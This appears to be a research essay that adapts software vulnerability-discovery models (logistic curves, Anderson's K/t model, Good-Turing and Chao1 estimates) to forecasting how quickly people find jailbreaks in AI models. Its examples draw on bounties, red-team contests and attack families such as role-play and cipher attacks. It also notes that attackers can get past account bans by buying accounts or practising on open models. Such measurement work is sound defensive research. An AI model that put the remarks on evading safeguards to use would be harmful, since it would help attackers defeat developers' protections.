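Account bans matter more for jailbreaks than for prompt injection. Someone who plants instructions in a web page has no account with the developer to lose, so bans hardly affect the results for ten of the twelve defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*. A jailbreaker risks losing an account, and none of these experiments appears to have included that risk. Suppose a developer closes an account after ten blocked messages, and a jailbreak takes 110 attempts, all blocked except the last. The attacker would lose ten accounts and succeed on the eleventh. Losing that many accounts would stop most casual users, but probably not someone who can buy accounts in bulk or practise on a similar open model first.

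Researchers could measure this directly by closing attackers' accounts under the developer's real rules and reporting how many accounts each successful jailbreak took. They would need the developer's help, because outsiders don't know the rules.

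## Software vulnerability discovery models applied to jailbreaks

Experiments on adaptive attackers measure how often a defence fails. A developer about to release a model would also like to know how many weaknesses remain and how quickly people will find them. Software engineers face the same questions when they release an operating system. For more than 20 years, some have tried to answer them by extrapolating a discovery curve, which plots the cumulative number of distinct flaws found against time or effort.

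For now, applying these methods to jailbreaks means arguing largely by analogy, because developers don't publish dated lists of the jailbreaks people find. FAR.AI's leaderboard is fairly close to a usable dataset, since Timm and colleagues count universal jailbreaks and estimate how many are near-copies. But they tested each AI model within a single week, so their counts don't provide a curve of discoveries over time.

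### The logistic model

Alhazmi and Malaiya (2005), in *Modeling the Vulnerability Discovery Process*, compared five models of how people find security flaws in operating systems. The logistic model, which they had proposed themselves, did best overall. Its equation is

dy/dt = Ay(B − y)

- y is the number of distinct flaws that people have found by time t.
- dy/dt is the rate at which they find new ones.
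- B is the total number they will eventually find.
- A is a constant that sets the pace. Analysts estimate it from the data.

The factor B − y shrinks as fewer flaws remain to be found, while y grows and represents the increasing attention a product gets as more people install it. The total number of flaws found therefore rises slowly at first, then faster, and then levels off in an S-shaped curve.

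To solve the equation, divide both sides by y(B − y) and integrate:

log(y/(B − y)) = ABt + constant

The ratio of found to unfound flaws therefore grows exponentially at the rate AB. Rearranging gives

y = B/(1 + BCe^(−ABt))

where C depends on how many flaws people know about at launch. If that number is y₀, then BC = (B − y₀)/y₀.

Suppose a new AI model has 100 weaknesses, AB is 0.2 a day, and people know of one weakness at launch. BC is then 99, and the curve runs as follows:

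| Day | Weaknesses known | New finds per day |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 7 | 4 | 0.8 |
| 14 | 14 | 2.4 |
| 23 | 50 | 5.0 |
| 30 | 80 | 3.2 |
| 45 | 99 | 0.2 |

A linear extrapolation from the first week gives about 14 known weaknesses by day 30, compared with 80 from the logistic model.

Having ten known weaknesses at launch instead of one moves the halfway mark from day 23 to day 11. A new AI model may well start partway up the curve, since Hall reports that 11 old jailbreaks worked on Fable 5 on its first day. If there are no known weaknesses at launch, the equation gives a discovery rate of zero forever, so it can't predict how long the first jailbreak will take.

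Alhazmi and Malaiya fitted the five models to the flaws found in three operating systems. For Windows 95, which had 50 known flaws and few new ones still being found, only the logistic model passed their statistical test. It also fitted Red Hat Linux 6.2 (118 flaws) best, although three other models passed too. For Windows XP (88 flaws), a model with a steadily rising discovery rate did better than the logistic model because the total number of known flaws hadn't started to level off.

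The Windows XP results show that early forecasts can be unreliable. The logistic model estimated an eventual total of about 108 flaws. An exponential model, which assumes that the rate of finds falls steadily from the start, estimated about 5,600. Both fitted the data acceptably because the two curves are almost the same over the first few years. A developer forecasting jailbreak discoveries in the first month after a launch would have the same difficulty, with much less data.

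The test was also too easy to pass. Each month's total includes all the earlier months, so the points on a cumulative curve aren't independent, and almost any smooth rising line will run close to them. Alhazmi and Malaiya themselves point out that a model that fits well may still forecast badly.

### Calendar time and effort

The logistic model accounts for changes in attackers' effort only indirectly, through the factor y. The other four models assume that effort stays constant. Alhazmi and Malaiya had also built a model based on effort, which they measured as the total time people spent using the software on all workstations. They report that the model fitted very well but that usage data can be very hard to collect.

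In the simplest model of this kind, every hour of attack uncovers the same fraction of the remaining flaws. If E is the total number of hours and λ is that fraction, then

y = B(1 − e^(−λE))

Suppose two AI models have 100 weaknesses each, and 1,000 hours of attack are enough to find half of them. The public spends 1,000 hours attacking the first model on launch day and finds 50 weaknesses. The second model is less famous and gets 100 hours of attack a day, so finding 50 takes ten days. The second model looks much more robust on a plot of weaknesses found against calendar time, but the two models have identical curves when the plot uses hours of attack instead.

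AI developers should find attackers' effort easier to measure than software companies did. Microsoft couldn't watch people probing Windows 95 on their own computers, whereas every attack on a hosted AI model goes through the developer's servers. The developer would still have to decide which conversations were attacks, and it would miss any preparation attackers did on other models. But even a rough count of suspicious attempts would probably predict new jailbreak discoveries better than the number of days since launch.

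### Anderson's asymmetry

An attacker needs only one flaw, while a defender has to find that same flaw first. Ross Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) puts numbers on the problem. Suppose a large product has a million flaws, and a tester would need a billion hours, on average, to find any particular one. An attacker with 1,000 hours expects to find

1,000,000 × 1,000/1,000,000,000 = 1 flaw

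In Anderson's example, the attacker has a day job, while the defender has the source code and dozens of people with doctorates. With ten million hours of testing, the defender expects to find 10,000 flaws, but the chance that these include the attacker's flaw is only ten million divided by a billion, or 1 per cent. Anderson gives 100,000 flaws and a 10 per cent chance, both ten times what his premises imply, so the correct figures make his argument stronger.

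The argument depends on all the flaws being equally hard to find, so that two testers nearly always find different ones. Suppose the product also has 100 easier flaws, each of which takes 100,000 hours on average to find. The attacker now expects to find two flaws, one of each kind, and the defender has almost certainly found all the easier ones already. If the defender repairs everything it has found, the number of flaws the attacker can expect to find drops by half, compared with only 1 per cent if there were no easier flaws.

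Some jailbreaks seem to be ones that few people would find, while others are found independently by many people. In Gray Swan's contest on hidden instructions, a single participant wrote the most widely applicable group of attacks, which suggests that another set of testers could easily have missed it. But people keep rediscovering cipher and role-play attacks, and a developer's own testers should find most of the simple versions.

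Anderson discusses three ways a defender might escape the trap. One is that perhaps only one flaw in a hundred affects security. The attacker would then need about 100 helpers, or somewhere to trade flaws with other attackers, but would still have far less work than the defender. Jailbreakers already have forums and chat groups where they can make such trades.

A single repair may also remove many flaws, as a new compiler might remove a class of memory errors. This is probably the most promising option for AI developers, because they can train a filter on one successful jailbreak and block many related ones. Anderson's last suggestion is to make the security-critical part of the system small enough to test thoroughly. A classifier that guards only against biological weapons is closer to that goal than a model that has to refuse every kind of harm.

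### How slowly flaws run out

A later paper, Anderson's *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, drops the assumption that all flaws are equally hard to find. Testers tend to find the easy ones first, so after a million hours of testing and repair, most of the remaining flaws are ones that would take more than a million hours to find. Under certain assumptions, the chance that the next test reveals a flaw is then roughly

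K/t

where t is the amount of testing so far and K depends on the quality of the original product. The expected number of finds between t₁ and t₂ is therefore K × log(t₂/t₁).

Suppose K is 10 and a developer's testers have spent 3,000 hours on a model, so they are now finding one new weakness every 300 hours. If the public spends another 27,000 hours, it should find about 23 more, and by then the rate will have fallen to one every 3,000 hours. Finding another 23 should take a further 270,000 hours, so discoveries keep slowing but never stop.

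Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, found a similar pattern when they ran two fuzzers on almost 300 open-source programs. A fuzzer is a program that generates huge numbers of inputs to make other software crash or misbehave. With twice the computing power, a fuzzer could find the same flaws in half the time. But to find more flaws in a fixed time, it had to multiply its computing power for each additional flaw, perhaps by two.

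They simulated the extra computing power by rescaling the timings of tests they had already run, and assumed that the machines would share every discovery instantly. Real machines would lose some time to coordination, so each new discovery would probably take even more computing power.

This pattern favors a developer that has already searched hard. Böhme and Falk imagine that Google's fuzzers have stopped finding flaws on 25,000 machines. Google then runs them on 2.5 million machines for a month, finds five critical flaws and repairs them. Böhme and Falk estimate that an attacker with the same fuzzers would need 250 million machines to find up to five more in a month.

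In Anderson's model, an attacker finds an unknown flaw with a tiny fraction of the defender's effort. In Böhme and Falk's, an attacker with twice the defender's machines has at most about a 15 per cent chance of finding one in a month. The results differ because Böhme and Falk's attacker uses the defender's own tool, and the defender has already found the flaws that the tool finds most easily. A developer that has thoroughly tested known jailbreak techniques can expect similar protection from people who recombine them, but someone who invents a new technique is much more like Anderson's attacker.

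Anderson reports that Rescorla also studied databases of real software flaws and concluded that discovery was depleting them very slowly. Given possible bias in the data, the rate of new finds might not have been falling at all. Alhazmi and Malaiya add that the trends Rescorla fitted were statistically significant for only one of four systems, Red Hat Linux 6.2.

The curve for Windows 95 did clearly level off, but by then few people still used it, and Alhazmi and Malaiya attribute this kind of levelling partly to reduced attention. Attention could easily shift between AI models too. Anthropic released a successor to Fable 5 less than three months after the original, so a drop in reports about the older model might mean only that jailbreakers had switched to the newer one.

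Alhazmi and Malaiya also tested a version of Anderson's K/t model, and it failed on all three operating systems. Anderson's t measures testing, but they used calendar months, so the result doesn't count heavily against the model, though it is a good reason not to use the formula with dates alone.

### Quiet periods and crowds

If nobody reports vulnerabilities for a long time, it may be only because nobody was looking. Anderson gives the example of the processors that banks use to protect cash machine PINs, which had been on the market for many years but got little attention outside the payment industry. Soon after researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, people found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective.

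Famous AI models rarely have a quiet period after launch, since people often claim jailbreaks within days. Alhazmi and Malaiya allow for this, noting that the slow start of the logistic curve may hardly appear when a product is heavily publicized before release. A quiet period is more likely for an obscure model or a difficult target. In Anthropic's public demonstration, nobody cleared every level in the first five days, and then four entrants did so over the next two days.

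Once a crowd starts looking for jailbreaks, it can soon overtake the developer's own testers, even if those testers have better access. Anderson makes this point about software, where testers who can read the source code may find flaws three to five times as fast as those who can't. Even if the insiders were 100 times as fast, tens of thousands of outside testers would quickly outdo a few dozen of them.

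But the number of users is a poor measure of how well they test software. When Anderson was writing, people reported about 50 security flaws a year in both Windows and Linux, although Windows had perhaps 10 to 20 times as many users. If every user had contributed equally to testing, Windows should have been 10 to 20 times as reliable. Anderson suggests that Linux may have started with better code or had users who were better at reporting problems.

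Attackers' motivation can also matter more than their numbers. Anderson says that evaluators paid by a vendor are often much worse at finding flaws than the people who attack the product after release. In the early 1990s, Sky TV encrypted the channel that showed *Star Trek*, and German students who could no longer watch it legally worked hard to break the encryption. A jailbreak forecast based on bounty hunters' results could therefore be too low even if the developer knew exactly how many hours the public would spend on attacks.

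### Good-Turing estimation

Fitting a discovery curve takes a long record of finds. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) recommends a quicker method from ecology that uses only the finds made so far. An ecologist who collects insects in a rainforest wants to know how many species are missing from the collection. The rare species in it are much more informative than the common ones, which any sample would include. If many species have turned up only once, there are probably others just as rare that haven't turned up at all.

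Böhme treats each test input as an insect and each kind of program behaviour as a species. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next input reveals something new is

f₁/n

where n is the number of inputs and f₁ is the number of species seen exactly once.

Suppose testers make 40 successful attacks on an AI model and sort them into 15 families, five of which contain only one attack. The estimate is that about 5/40, or 12.5 per cent, of further successes should come from families that nobody has seen. If we set aside each of the 40 attacks in turn, the other 39 include its family in all but five cases, so the next success has roughly a 5 in 40 chance of coming from a new family.

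The estimate is rough because it is based on so few attacks. Two more families found only once would raise it to 17.5 per cent, and two fewer would lower it to 7.5 per cent. It is also a chance per successful attack, not per attempt. If the testers needed 10,000 attempts to get their 40 successes, the chance that the next attempt reveals a new family is about 5 in 10,000.

Another formula from ecology, Chao1, estimates the number of families still missing:

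((n − 1)/n) × f₁²/(2f₂)

where f₂ is the number of families seen exactly twice. If f₂ is four in this example, about three families are missing. That may be too low, because extremely rare families have little effect on either count. A further formula in Böhme's paper then predicts two or three new families in the next 40 successes. Böhme notes that ecologists normally extrapolate only to twice the original sample size, however, and the public may make hundreds of times as many attempts as the testers did.

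*Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) adds that when testers haven't found any errors, Good-Turing gives an upper bound on the chance of one, because the first error would be a new kind of behaviour. Suppose 10,000 jailbreak attempts all fail, and testers sort the model's replies by which safeguard stopped the attack and how. If 12 kinds of reply appeared only once, the chance of seeing any new kind is about 12 in 10,000, and the chance of a jailbreak should be no higher. In this case the rule of three gives a tighter limit, 3 in 10,000, without any sorting.

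#### When the odds change

Good-Turing estimates assume that the chance of finding each species stays the same throughout the test. Fuzzers break this assumption because they build on inputs that have already worked, and Böhme's results show that this can cause large errors. After ten minutes, a fuzzer had run 70.5 per cent of the statements in an image-processing library. The forecast for 15 minutes was 71.7 per cent, but the fuzzer reached 83.3 per cent. Most of the other forecasts for this library were within about one percentage point of the actual figure.

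In longer tests on six programs, Böhme found that the estimates became more accurate as the fuzzer generated more inputs. Estimates for jailbreaks may not improve in the same way with more attempts, because one published technique can suddenly change what thousands of people try.

The estimates also apply only to what a particular search could find. Böhme compares this to a net that can't catch insects smaller than its mesh. FAR.AI's random search combines 67 techniques, so statistics from its results could help predict how many more combinations would work, but they couldn't predict the effect of adding another technique.

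### Where jailbreaks differ from software flaws

#### Counting them

Software engineers can often tell that two reports describe the same flaw because both lead to the same lines of code. Jailbreaks can't be matched this way, so testers have to decide what counts as one family, and that decision can completely change an estimate. If the testers in the Good-Turing example treat every wording as a separate family, each of the 40 families appears only once and the estimate is 100 per cent. If they sort the same attacks into role-play, disguised text and gradual escalation, with several attacks in each, the estimate is zero.

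Timm and colleagues offer a more objective approach. To measure how alike two attacks are, they divide the number of techniques the attacks share by the number that appear in either, leaving out any technique common to all attacks. They use these overlaps to calculate an effective number of distinct successes. Ten equally strong attacks with no overlap count as ten. If every pair overlaps by half, they count as

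10²/(10 + 90 × 0.5) = 1.8

This makes the counting repeatable, but two attacks can exploit different weaknesses even if they share most of their techniques, or the same weakness even if they share none.

The software models also count every flaw equally, which Alhazmi and Malaiya list as a limitation. This is probably a bigger problem for jailbreaks. An AI model with 50 narrow jailbreaks that reveal nothing dangerous may be much safer than one with a single universal jailbreak for biological weapons, but its discovery curve would look much worse. A developer would need separate curves for narrow and universal jailbreaks, and the universal curve might have only a few points.

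#### Repairs and new versions

A software patch usually removes one flaw and leaves most of the program unchanged, but retraining an AI model can change how it responds to almost anything, so B may go up or down. FAR.AI's results for Grok are consistent with this. The newer version did better on biology, but random search found more universal jailbreaks in it overall.

The contrast with software is partly one of degree. Anderson notes that companies keep adding new code, whose flaws can cancel out the benefit of fixing old ones. An analyst could start a new curve each time a developer changes its safeguards, but each curve would then include fewer discovered jailbreaks.

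Old techniques also carry over to new models. Alhazmi and Malaiya treat each release of an operating system as independent, although they acknowledge that successive versions share a lot of code. *Quantifying Cross-Release Vulnerability Discovery in Software*, accepted for publication in November 2025, extends this kind of model to several releases, so that finding a flaw in one version can help people find similar flaws in others. The extended model seems a better starting point for jailbreaks, if it also allows for techniques that spread between companies.

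How much carries over from one model to the next again depends on whether we count prompts or tricks. Timm and colleagues expect word-for-word copies of public jailbreaks to work less well, because developers block the exact text, while the underlying trick often still works in a new form. Counting prompts would therefore make each new model look more independent of the last than counting tricks would.

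#### A total that may not exist

The logistic model assumes a fixed total number of flaws, B. This is reasonable for an operating system, which has a finite amount of code. But people can keep inventing ways to phrase a request, so the number of jailbreaks may have no useful limit. B might still be finite if it counts the language model's underlying weaknesses, but nobody knows how to list those.

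The K/t model does not require a total number of weaknesses, which makes it more plausible for jailbreaks. It still assumes that developers repair each weakness as soon as someone finds it and that weaknesses are independent. Both assumptions can fail for software too. Anderson cites a study of IBM mainframes in which IBM fixed flaws the eighth time customers reported them. A developer mostly needs to know how many serious jailbreaks to expect next month, and it can estimate that without knowing the total.

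### Records that would let the models be fitted

The most useful change would be to keep duplicate reports, because Good-Turing estimation depends on knowing which jailbreak families people found once and which they found several times. Forty reports of one jailbreak suggest a very different system from single reports of 40 different ones. A bounty that pays only the first finder discourages others from reporting the same jailbreak, and a developer that merges repeated reports into one entry loses the count.

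For each successful attack, a developer would also need to record:

- the date, and the number of attempts or hours the attacker had spent
- the exact version of the model and its safeguards
- a code for the attacker, because one person's finds are likely to resemble each other
- the family it belongs to, as judged by two people who follow a written rule and can't see each other's answers
- whether the attacker started from a technique that was already public
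- the date when a repair took effect.

The developer would also have to record the hours spent by unsuccessful attackers. Otherwise, jailbreaks would look much easier to find than they are.

Small sample sizes would still be a problem. The three operating systems that Alhazmi and Malaiya studied each had between 50 and 118 known flaws, collected over several years. In Anthropic's later bounties, participants found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in the weakest classifier system and one in the strongest. A logistic curve has three constants to estimate, so 13 points would give a very uncertain fit, and a single point could not determine them. The developer could test the method on narrow jailbreaks, which are more common, but universal ones might follow a different curve.

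Alhazmi and Malaiya report that forecasts improve as data accumulates and when analysts use earlier products to limit the plausible values of the constants. A developer could use its previous models in the same way, fit a curve to the first two weeks after launch, publish a forecast for the next two, and compare it with what people found. Outsiders could check the result from dates, hours and family labels alone, so the developer wouldn't have to release any working prompts.
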